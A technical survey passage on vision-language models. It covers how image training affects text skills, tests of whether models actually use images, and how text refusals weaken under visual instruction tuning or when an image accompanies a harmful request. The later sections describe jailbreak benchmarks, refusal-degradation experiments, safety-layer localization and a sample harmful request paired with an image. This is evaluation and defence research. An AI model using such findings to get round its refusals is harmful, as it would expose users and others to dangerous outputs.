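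Model size is a bigger concern. To account for it, Liew and colleagues added a term for the general benefit of larger models and let the caption shift shrink as $N^{-0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. They checked this rule against a 3.5-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. Between the two model sizes in the timing experiment, however, the gap in caption loss fell by 40%, less than the 51% the rule predicts. The rule also predicts that the shift would shrink another 17-fold between 3.5 billion parameters and the 1.04 trillion of Kimi K2.5, but the experiments provide no data in that range. It is also unclear whether $N$ should count all the parameters of a model like Kimi K2.5, which uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

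The fitted numbers also depend on the training settings. Liew and colleagues held the learning rate at $4 \times 10^{-4}$ through both periods, forty times *GroundAnything*'s peak rate for the language model. Lowering the rate at the end narrowed the difference between early and late fusion but didn't reverse it. A developer using a lower learning rate may therefore see less forgetting than the law predicts. Liew and colleagues advise others to fit the formula to their own runs rather than treat its values as constants.

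### What images contribute in native training

Training on captioned images instead of plain text changes two things at once, because captioned images add both visual input and a different style of writing. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by training pairs of models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. Both models in each pair received the same captions and documents, but one had every image patch replaced with the same blank vector. The models came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, and none had a separate pretrained encoder.

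The images made almost no difference to learning from plain text. At equal amounts of computation, the text losses of the paired models differed by at most 0.13%, and their average scores on 15 text benchmarks were close. On image-text data, removing the images raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% at the largest, so the benefit of seeing the images grew with scale.

Some of what the models learned from images carried over to text-only questions. On 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3% with images in its training data and 39.9% without them. On Blocksworld, which asks for the moves needed to rearrange a stack of blocks, it scored 27.6% with images and 21.0% without. The average gain varied across model sizes. It was 3.6 points for the 128-million-parameter model and about 1.2 for two larger ones, so it is too early to predict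 the gain for bigger models. The gain was most consistent on tasks that require tracking positions, such as following a route.

These results suggest that the text penalty in Liew and colleagues' experiments comes mainly from the captions' wording and the smaller share of ordinary text, and much less from the images. The smaller penalty for web documents fits this explanation, as does the finding in *Beyond Language Modeling* that captions unlike ordinary text made a model worse at predicting text. Wu and colleagues would need a third model, trained on text alone, to measure the penalty itself, because both models in each of their pairs trained on the captions.

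Earlier work on native training focused on building models that could handle both images and text. Chameleon (2024) converts images into discrete tokens, much like words, while Transfusion (2024) combines next-token prediction for text with a diffusion method for images. Later studies fitted scaling laws to such models. One of these, by several of the same researchers as *More Than Seeing*, added image-text data to a fixed amount of text and also found better spatial reasoning, but the additional captions could have caused the improvement. The comparison with blank images makes that explanation less likely.

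## Checking that the language model uses the image

A vision-language model can answer questions about images correctly while hardly using the images, because the language model may already know the answer or the question may give it away. Developers can check for this by changing the image and comparing the answers, or by examining the hidden states.

### Withholding or damaging the image

The simplest test is to rerun a benchmark without its images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The team also fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Given held-out questions without the X-rays, this model beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

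The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images can overstate how much it can answer from the text alone, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. When Lee and colleagues withheld the images from single-image BLINK tasks, GLM-5.2 kept 82% of its score, but that remaining score was no better than random guessing, so the text gave the model no useful clues. On MMMU-Pro, its score without images was well above chance, so the text did help.

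Chance can be too low a baseline for a model tested without images. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models without images answered "0" to every question in one task and "3" to every question in another, scoring 51% and 43%. A developer should therefore compare a model's score without images with the best score possible from giving the same answer to every question.

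The blind score also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe missing images, and that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing and asked to guess. Testing only with such a prompt would underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone. Some models also return empty responses. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 did so for 79% of the questions asked without images, which left few questions for a fair comparison.

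Better questions reduce these problems. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

Developers can also replace or damage the image. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaces it with a black image, random noise, or a picture containing none of the objects in the question. Partial damage is harder to interpret, because a model that depends on the image can still score well when part of it is missing. On a yes/no test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 94% to 88% at the milder of two blackout settings, but without any image the model answered "no" every time and scored 50%. Lee and colleagues found that moderate noise caused no clear loss in GLM-5.3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, while severe noise cut it from 62.7% to 41.3%, about the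 same as its score without an image.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images in seven steps and counted the answers that never changed. Random yes/no guesses would match the original answer at all seven steps only once in 128 cases. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, about half of the answers stayed the same even under the strongest blur, which hid the outlines of objects. More than 90% of these answers were correct. Some may have been justified, since a blurred kitchen still has the colours of a kitchen, but a model can evidently answer many of the benchmark's questions correctly with little visual detail.

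### Swapping the image

Withholding the image measures how much it helps the model on average. Swapping the image for another tests whether the model follows what is shown when that contradicts the usual answer. The question stays the same, and the two images differ only in the detail that determines the answer.

Zhou and colleagues used 197 such pairs, including an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same number after the edit. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar failure across 16 models, whose accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on edited ones. People still counted almost perfectly on the edited images, even though these were synthetic and might have been harder to read. Most of the models' wrong answers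 were the usual count.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swaps the image after the model has written its reasoning, then asks the model to look again. A model that repeats its old answer is probably relying on its earlier text.

Swapping in a completely different picture makes a test that is easier to prepare but weaker, because a model can pass by recognising the general scene and still miss the details that a user asks about.

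### Caption loss and scores by task

Caption loss is available throughout training, but it reflects skill at predicting captions as well as use of visual information. In *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on up to 1.8 million captions. The loss kept falling after benchmark scores levelled off at around one million captions. In another run, the loss dropped sharply at the start of a second pass through the data because the model was fitting captions it had already seen, while the scores stayed about the same.

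A more useful measure is how much the loss on held-out captions rises when the correct image is replaced with another one. Words that can be guessed from the text alone contribute little to this difference because their probabilities barely depend on the image. The measure still covers only what captions mention, so a model could do well on it and be unable to count.

Benchmark scores cover more skills, but an average can hide failures. GLM-5.2's connector improved judgments of spatial relations but worsened judgments of lightness. Developers should therefore compare scores with and without images for each type of task. They should also count responses that the scoring program cannot read, because a formatting problem can otherwise be mistaken for poor vision.

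### Deriving the Modality Integration Rate

Huang and colleagues designed MIR to measure the modality gap, the distance between a model's image and text representations, before instruction tuning and without labelled answers. By default, they collect the model's hidden states at every layer for 100 images and unrelated news text.

1. Scale the vectors. Hidden states tend to get longer in deeper layers, so raw distances from different layers are not comparable. If layer $k$ has $s$ text vectors $t_{k,j}$, the scale is

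$$\alpha_k = \frac{s}{\sum_{j=1}^{s}\lVert t_{k,j}\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_k$ gives the text vectors an average length of 1. The image vectors get the same multiplier, so if they were ten times longer than the text vectors before, they stay ten times longer.

2. Remove outliers, which are vectors whose lengths lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

3. At each layer, compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the image vectors ($v$) and text vectors ($t$), then the Fréchet distance between them:

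$$D_k = \lVert\mu_v-\mu_t\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_v) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_t) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma_v\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term compares the centres of the two clouds of vectors. The other terms together compare their spread and shape.

4. Add up the layers and take the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log\sum_k D_k.$$

If a model has two layers and each hidden state is a single number, the distance simplifies to $(\mu_v-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_v-\sigma_t)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

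| | Original values | Scaled values | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, text | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, image | 4, 8, 12 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer 2, text | 10, 20, 30 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2, image | 10, 30, 50 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The distance is $3^2+1.5^2=11.25$ in layer 1 and $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ in layer 2. The sum is 11.75, and its natural logarithm is 2.46. Without scaling, the distances would be 45 and 200, which would make layer 2 look worse. One layer with a large gap can determine most of the result, as layer 1 does here.

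### Why a smaller gap need not mean better understanding

Lower MIR often accompanies better performance when the model design stays the same. When Huang and colleagues lowered the connector's learning rate from 0.003 to 0.0003, MIR fell from 3.58 to 2.81, and the average benchmark score after instruction tuning rose from 58.7 to 60.0. They also added a learned scale and shift for the visual tokens at each layer of LLaVA-1.5, which lowered MIR from 3.37 to 3.16 and raised the average score from 59.1 to 60.6.

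But MIR compares whole sets of vectors and doesn't measure whether any one vector has the right meaning. If a faulty connector swapped the visual tokens of a dog photo and a car photo, the language model would describe a car when shown the dog, but the means and covariances at its input would not change. Huang and colleagues found that MIR was about the same when they paired images with unrelated news as when they used the images' own captions. They count this as an advantage because MIR depends little on the choice of test data, but it also means that MIR does not test understanding.

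MIR is less reliable for comparing different designs. In their experiments, a model with a Q-Former had an MIR of 3.67 and an average score of 53.7, while one with an MLP connector trained on short captions had nearly the same MIR, 3.59, but scored 63.8. Yu and colleagues found that the gap in early layers grew with more training, even though their small vision-language models got better at answering image questions. The later layers then closed the gap. MIR is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints of one design, with an image-removal test to confirm the result.

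### Where image concepts appear

Yu and colleagues designed Deep Pre-Alignment on the view that much of the translation of image features into text-like ones happens in a language model's early layers. Results from the logit lens seem to support this. The logit lens scores a word $w$ at layer $l$ by taking the dot product $u_w^\top h_l$ of the hidden state $h_l$ and the word's output-layer vector $u_w$. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that, in the late layers, visual tokens matched words for the objects in their patches. When Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a photo of a dog on grass, "dog" started to outscore "grass" on the dog's patches only in the middle layers.

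The logit lens assumes that early layers represent words in the same coordinates as the output layer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the output vector for "dog" is (1, 0), and the remaining layers swap the two numbers. An early state of (0, 1) will become (1, 0) and produce the word "dog", but its logit-lens score is 0. A Jacobian lens accounts for the remaining layers by measuring how a small change in the early state would change the word's final score:

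$$v_{w,l} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial(u_w^\top h_{\text{final}})}{\partial h_l}\right], \qquad \text{score} = v_{w,l}^\top h_l.$$

In the example, $v_{w,l}$ is (0, 1) and the score is 1. For GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues averaged the derivative over 23 images. With this lens, the dog's patches matched "dog" from layer 12, and the grass patches still matched "grass". The logit lens was also biased towards certain words. On patches of cats, "dog" scored higher than "cat" until about layer 45.

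Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate object patches from background patches using only the connector's output. It reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a random object patch scored higher than a random background patch 96% of the time. Using all 78 layers of the language model raised the AUC by at most 0.03. They conclude that the connector's output already contains the concepts. The probe alone is weak evidence for this because finding an object is easier than naming it.

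Lee and colleagues found stronger support by intervening on the visual tokens. When they added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the visual tokens of dogs, "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests. Random directions and other controls changed the answer in at most one test. The same intervention almost never worked in three smaller Qwen3 models, so the result may not apply to every language model.

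*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found readable concepts in smaller models by comparing visual tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million captions. With this method, a GPT-5 judge found that 68% of visual tokens across 15 models had a nearby word that fitted the image, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Visual tokens entering the first layer were usually most similar to text states from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. The connector's output apparently resembles words the model has already processed in context more than entries in the embedding table.

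#### How both observations can hold

In GLM-5.2, the cosine similarity between the average visual token and the average text token rises from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 at layer 77. The averages show only where each set of tokens is centred, while concepts depend on differences between visual tokens, so this rise doesn't show that concepts form gradually.

Suppose a dog patch is (10, 0, 1), a grass patch is (10, 0, −1), and the average text token is (0, 10, 0). The average visual token, (10, 0, 0), is at right angles to the text average, but the third number still separates dog from grass. If later layers add (−6, 10, 0) to both patches, the cosine similarity of the averages rises from 0 to 0.93, while the difference between dog and grass stays the same.

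The connector can therefore supply the concepts while the language model's layers move them closer to text. Moving them may still use up layers, as Yu and colleagues argue. Later layers can also do further useful work on the image. *LoopVL* runs visual tokens through the same layers more than once, and its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks tested when the team kept those tokens fixed during the second pass.

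### When the model has the evidence but doesn't use it

Finding a concept in the hidden states does not mean that it affects the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material and shape of objects, then used probes to look for the object and the correct attribute. The probes found both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

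Probes can also rely on misleading cues, such as predicting that any table is wooden. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the objects and measured how often the probes stopped finding the evidence. They used this rate to calculate lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds assume that the probes report that evidence is missing at least as often when it is absent as when noise has weakened it.

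Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found the evidence, and 12% of the others. This supports the diagnosis, although most of the errors remained. The best layer to probe also varied. In Qwen, evidence of material was strong in the early layers, while evidence of colour rose sharply near the final layers.

Zhou and colleagues tested at which layer information from the image reaches the position where the model answers. They ran the model on an edited image, took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, and put it into a run with the normal image, one layer at a time. In the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect on the answer scores was small until layer 27, where it more than tripled. Swaps at earlier layers may do little partly because later layers still attend to the normal image's visual tokens. The result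 is therefore consistent with the connector delivering concepts at the image positions from the start, because those concepts may reach the answer position only in later layers.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The score barely changes without images | The text gives the answers away, or a constant answer scores well | Compare the blind score with the best constant answer |
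| Images help on average, but edited details do not change the answer | The model did not encode the detail, or follows the usual answer anyway | Probe the hidden states for the edited detail |
| The model misses small print | The encoder lost it, or the connector did | Probe the encoder's output and the connector's output separately |
| Caption loss falls but benchmark scores do not rise | The model is memorising captions, or learning details the benchmarks do not test | Compare the loss on held-out captions with the right and wrong images |
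| MIR is low but answers are poor | Visual tokens have the wrong content, or the model does not use it | Probe the visual tokens, then increase attention to the relevant object |
| The logit lens finds no concept in early layers | The concept is absent, or is in different coordinates | Use a Jacobian lens or compare with text states from other layers |
| Scores are near chance with several images | The model cannot compare them, or its answers are unreadable | Count unreadable responses and score the answer options directly |

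## Testing whether text refusals survive visual training

Joint training and instruction tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even for text-only requests. The changed-weights term from the first section measures this loss. It is the finished model's unsafe-response rate on harmful text requests minus the original language model's rate.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should receive the requests in the same prompt format and without an image, because even a blank image can affect refusals. In *VLM-Guard* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 15% of harmful requests sent as text alone and to 34% of the same requests sent with a blank image. System prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, can also affect refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, therefore kept the system prompt the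 same before and after each round of training.

Using the same requests for both models makes the result more precise. Suppose a developer sends 200 requests to each model, and the original gives 20 harmful answers and the finished model 60. Comparing the answers request by request might show that 45 went from safe to harmful and 5 from harmful to safe. The rise of 20 percentage points then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for two separate samples of 200. Reading the 45 newly harmful answers would also show which subjects are affected.

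A model that refuses everything has an unsafe-response rate of zero, so the test also needs harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest is a benchmark of such requests, including how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

A judge model usually scores the answers, because there are too many for people to read. The result depends on whether the judge looks for refusals or for harm. A model asked how to screen job applicants by race might respond with advice on avoiding discrimination, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful requests with both a refusal classifier and Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses (about 11%). In 92% of these disagreements, the classifier found no refusal but Llama Guard rated the response safe.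 A developer who counted every non-refusal as harmful would therefore overstate the damage. It also helps to check that the answers make sense, because a model that writes nonsense gives few harmful answers.

Finally, the developer should test saved copies of the model from several points in training. The results show when the refusals weakened, which helps identify the stage responsible.

### Llama 2 before and after visual training

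Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether text refusals survive visual training in LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, with a connector stage and then one pass of instruction tuning. Training took about six hours on four H100 GPUs.

Harmful training examples could have explained a loss of refusals, so the team removed them before training. They used Llama Guard 3 to check the questions and answers and a separate classifier to detect explicit images, and dropped any example that either flagged. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge the finished model's answers, so the training text contained nothing that the judge would have classified as unsafe. The image filter was narrower and may have let through violent pictures.

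The team measured safety on text with SORRY-Bench, which tests how reliably a model refuses many kinds of unsafe request, and WildJailbreak, which tests whether refusals hold when users try to get around them. They used XSTest to measure over-refusal. They repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B but reported only the average of its two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on WildJailbreak | Average unsafe rate | Over-refusal on XSTest |
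|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, original | 6.5% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, after visual training | 26.2% | 58.1% | 54.4% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna, original | – | – | 11.6% | 27.3% |
| Vicuna, after visual training | – | – | 58.7% | 25.3% |

The rise in unsafe answers from 10.4% to 54.4% mostly reflects WildJailbreak, which apparently supplied almost nine-tenths of the requests. If WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench had counted equally, the average would have risen from 8.7% to 42.2%. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers quadrupled, but the finished model still answered safely about three-quarters of the time. Visual training therefore seems to have weakened refusals most when users tried to get around them.

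The over-refusal figures are less certain because the paper describes the scoring in two ways, as a search for refusal keywords and as a judgment by GPT-4. The choice of scoring method probably can't explain a fall of 48 points. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused two-thirds of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent safety came from refusing anything that sounded dangerous.

Visual training barely changed the model's other abilities. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, although its mathematics score fell from 17.8% to 16.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that steady scores on ordinary text mean that refusals are intact. By contrast, in *Locate-then-Merge* (2025), Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most language benchmarks after visual instruction tuning.

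The finished LLaMA-2 model also answered 96.2% of requests on image benchmarks unsafely. The original model could not take images, so this rate has no earlier baseline and can't be used to measure how much safety visual training removed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues show that two language models of the same size lost safety during visual training under one recipe. They conclude that this loss is inevitable, even with filtered data, but their results don't support so broad a claim. Filtering may still have reduced the loss, since the LLaMA-2 experiment had no unfiltered run for comparison. The Vicuna model may not have been trained on filtered data. The paper reports identical scores on all four measures for this model and the publicly released LLaVA-1.5, so the two rows may describe a single model, and LLaVA-1.5's developers did not apply this filter.

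#### Comparisons that include an image

A few months earlier, *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three released vision-language models with related chat models. In 1,800 hand-labelled responses, all three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their text-only counterparts. LLaVA-1.5 13B's rate was higher than Vicuna 13B's by 6 percentage points on plain requests and by 27.5 points when the prompts also tried to bypass refusals. The larger gap on the bypass prompts resembles the WildJailbreak result.

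However, the vision-language models always received an image, either blank or related to the question, so the comparison combines the effects of changed weights and changed inputs. The image could account for a good part of the difference, given how much a blank one raised LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate in *VLM-Guard*.

### The stage in which refusals weakened

In the 2025 conference version, Lee and colleagues plot safety scores every 400 steps, up to step 10,000. The unsafe-response rate on text rose as training went on. Their plots use the label "VL adaptation" for both the connector stage and instruction tuning, but the measured steps must belong to instruction tuning.

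The main reason is that the language model stayed frozen in the connector stage, so a plot of that stage would show a flat line for text requests. The amount of data also fits, since 10,000 steps at 64 examples per step use 640,000 examples, close to the 665,000 in LLaVA-1.5's instruction set. One pass over the connector stage's 558,000 captioned images would have ended after about 8,700 steps.

The experiment therefore tests instruction tuning that updates the language model, but not long joint training on captions and web documents. In joint training, the answers look less like a helpful assistant's, and ordinary text often makes up part of the data.

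### Whether changes in layers 6 to 14 cause the loss

Lee, Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in "safety layers", a set of middle layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) identified in several chat models. Li, Yao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last position of the prompt. In the early layers, the hidden states for a harmful request and a normal one differed about as much as those for two normal requests. From the middle layers on, the difference between harmful and normal requests grew. To find the exact range, they scaled up the weights of candidate layers and checked how refusals changed. In Llama 3 8B, multiplying the weights of layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9.

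In LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, the safety layers were layers 6 to 14. Lee, Kim and colleagues sent harmful questions to the original model and the visually trained one and compared their hidden states layer by layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers, and as low as 0.2 near the output. Similarity in the safety layers was already fairly low at step 400 and fell further as training continued.

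This comparison cannot show which layers' weights matter, because a change in one layer alters the input to every later one. Suppose each layer of the trained model turns the hidden state 2.5 degrees further from its original direction. The cosine similarity would be 0.97 after six layers, 0.82 after 14 and 0.17 after 32, even though every layer changed by the same amount. The reported comparison also used only harmful questions. If hidden states for harmless questions moved just as far, the shift would be a general effect of visual training rather than one specific to refusals.

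#### Freezing the layers

The freezing test is better evidence because it controls which weights can change. Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated instruction tuning with different groups of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Number frozen | Unsafe on text | Over-refusal | Score on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.6% | 25.1% | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 9 | 41.3% | 27.4% | 65.2 |
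| 15 to 31 | 17 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the unsafe-response rate by 17.3 points without reducing the score on image questions. Freezing the top 17 layers gave no protection, so the benefit evidently depended on which layers were frozen, not just on having fewer trainable weights. With Vicuna, the same method lowered the rate from 58.7% to 47.6%.

Most of the damage remained, however. Freezing layers 6 to 14 prevented about 36% of the rise from LLaMA-2 Chat's initial 10.4%, and about 24% of the rise for Vicuna. The frozen weights did not change, so the remaining damage must have come from changes elsewhere in the model, and layers 6 to 14 can be at most part of the cause.

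The test also leaves the boundaries of the range unclear, because it did not include freezing other nine-layer blocks, such as layers 3 to 11 or 10 to 18, which might have worked as well. The run without freezing scored 58.6% here but 54.4% in the main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference. If that gap reflects ordinary variation between runs, the rise from 58.6% to 61.6% with the top layers frozen means little, although the 17.3-point reduction is much larger than the gap.

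*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal behaviour in blocks near the middle of the network, which gives the general location some support. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that removing an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, reduced refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. If refusals rely on so few neurons, training could damage them without much effect on other skills. But the study examined finished models and did not track how visual training had changed these neurons.

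Knowing where refusals are located in a model also does little to help protect them under harsher conditions. When Lee, Lee and colleagues trained models on openly harmful data, freezing the published safety layers preserved refusals no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

A stronger causal test would swap layers between the original and the visually trained model. If putting the original layers 6 to 14 back into the trained model restored its refusals, changes in those layers would be necessary for the loss. If putting the trained layers into the original model removed its refusals, the changes would be enough to cause the loss. Swapping other blocks of nine layers would show whether the effect is specific to layers 6 to 14.

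### Harmless text training weakens refusals too

Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already measured a smaller loss in 2023, when they trained the same LLaMA-2 chat model on LLaVA's instruction data. They also trained it on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary text datasets of instructions with helpful answers. Each run made one pass through the data.

| Training data | Contains images | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
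|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | Yes | 0% | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | No | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | No | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The loss of refusals therefore does not require images. The visual dataset did slightly more damage than either text set, but the datasets also differed in size, subject and style, so the images may not have caused the extra damage. Testing this would require training two models on the same questions and answers, one with the real images and one with blank images. Wu and colleagues used blank images this way to study language skills, and their method would work equally well for refusals.

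These increases are much smaller than the 44-point increase in Lee, Kim and colleagues' experiment. Different requests and judges probably explain much of the difference. The training settings may also contribute, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that smaller batches and higher learning rates generally made the loss of refusals worse. They used 128 examples per step, while Lee, Kim and colleagues used 64 at the same learning rate.

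Newer language models have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refused less reliably after training only on school mathematics problems, though training on harmful data did more damage. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on Dolly made Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B substantially more harmful.

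#### Why harmless answers have this effect

*DataShield* (2026) argues that training on harmless data leaves a model able to recognise harm but makes it more likely to comply with any request. A dataset of a few hundred thousand questions, nearly all with helpful answers, would encourage this compliance. Filters for harmful content can't remove these examples, because nothing in them is harmful.

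The LLaMA-2 results fit this explanation well. Visual training made the model more likely to answer both harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful. Vicuna's results fit less well, because its unsafe-response rate rose by 47 points while over-refusal fell by only two. If training had simply made Vicuna more compliant, over-refusal should have dropped further. A larger drop was possible, since some other vision-language models in the same study refused fewer than 15% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

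One possible reason is that XSTest and WildJailbreak test different behaviors. Vicuna might still refuse requests that contain alarming words but no longer resist users' attempts to bypass refusals. Testing that would require harmless requests written in the same style as those in WildJailbreak.

A more specific possible explanation is that training changes the refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked this direction in three language models during text instruction tuning, using cosine similarity to compare it with the original. It drifted in all three, most sharply early in training and strongly in the layers near the output. If the later layers still respond to the old direction, a model could recognise a harmful request yet fail to refuse it. The paper presents the drift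 only as a possible cause of the safety loss.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several other explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, so a small change in how answers begin could undo it. A model may also drift back towards its pretraining behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. These explanations can all be true at once, and they all apply to visual instruction tuning, though none of them depends on images.

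### Newer models and later safety training

No one seems to have directly repeated the LLaMA-2 experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Many studies test only finished vision-language models. For example, *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models often failed to refuse harmful text, but it has no results for the original language models, so it doesn't show that visual training was responsible.

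The closest evidence on newer systems comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who sent harmful text requests without images to ten models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was a refusal. They class four of the models as natively multimodal, which may not mean that those models were trained on images from the first step.

| Model | How the study classes it | Harmful text requests refused |
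|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapted from a language model | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Adapted from a language model | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Adapted from a language model | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Adapted from a language model | 97.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Adapted from a language model | 92.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Adapted from a language model | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Natively multimodal | 99.6% |
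| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Natively multimodal | 98.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Natively multimodal | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Natively multimodal | 79.2% |

The weakest model failed to refuse 20.8% of these requests, so none of the ten can have ended up with a loss as large as 44 points on this test. The adapted models refused 92.4% of them on average, and the natively multimodal ones refused 93.0%. This gives no sign that native training protects text refusals better, but the models differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

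High refusal rates in a finished model could mean that visual training did little harm, or that later safety training repaired the damage. When Lee, Kim and colleagues gave their LLaMA-2 model safety training after visual training, its unsafe-response rate on text fell from 54.4% to 0.7%, though over-refusal rose sharply. Later safety training can therefore repair the damage. The newer models' scores are consistent with such repair, but the study does not compare different orders of training. The requests were also direct, and the LLaMA-2 model did much worse on WildJailbreak than on SORRY-Bench.

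If a model is trained on images before it learns to refuse anything, it has no baseline refusal rate from before visual training. The risk of losing refusals in such a model comes from any visual training after its safety training. Kimi K2.5, for example, went through reinforcement learning on visual tasks after its instruction tuning, and the text benchmarks that improved during that stage do not measure refusals.

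Developers could test whether a model's text refusals survive visual training by sending it the same text requests before that training, after it, and again after the final safety training. For a natively multimodal model, the first useful measurement would come right after safety training, and developers could repeat it after each later stage that includes images.

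## Testing whether refusals carry over from text to images

A model that still refuses harmful text requests after visual training may answer one that comes with an image. Developers can measure this changed-inputs effect, described in the first section, by sending the finished model the same requests with and without an image.

The result depends on what the image contains. A tester can keep the request in text and add an unrelated picture, such as a photo of a beach next to "How do I make a bomb?", to see whether the presence of visual tokens weakens refusals. Or the tester can move the harmful part into the picture, pairing "How do I make this?" with a photo of a bomb. The model must then recognise the bomb before it can refuse. Studies often discuss both tests as a single problem, although newer models do much better on one than on the other.

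### Attaching an image to a harmful text request

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless image that isn't needed to answer the question. They asked each question with its image, with a blank image, with a written caption instead of the image, and alone. The table gives the rates of unsafe responses, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B.

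| Model | Own image | Blank image | Caption instead | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.5% | 56.9% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 31.8% | 38.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 52.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

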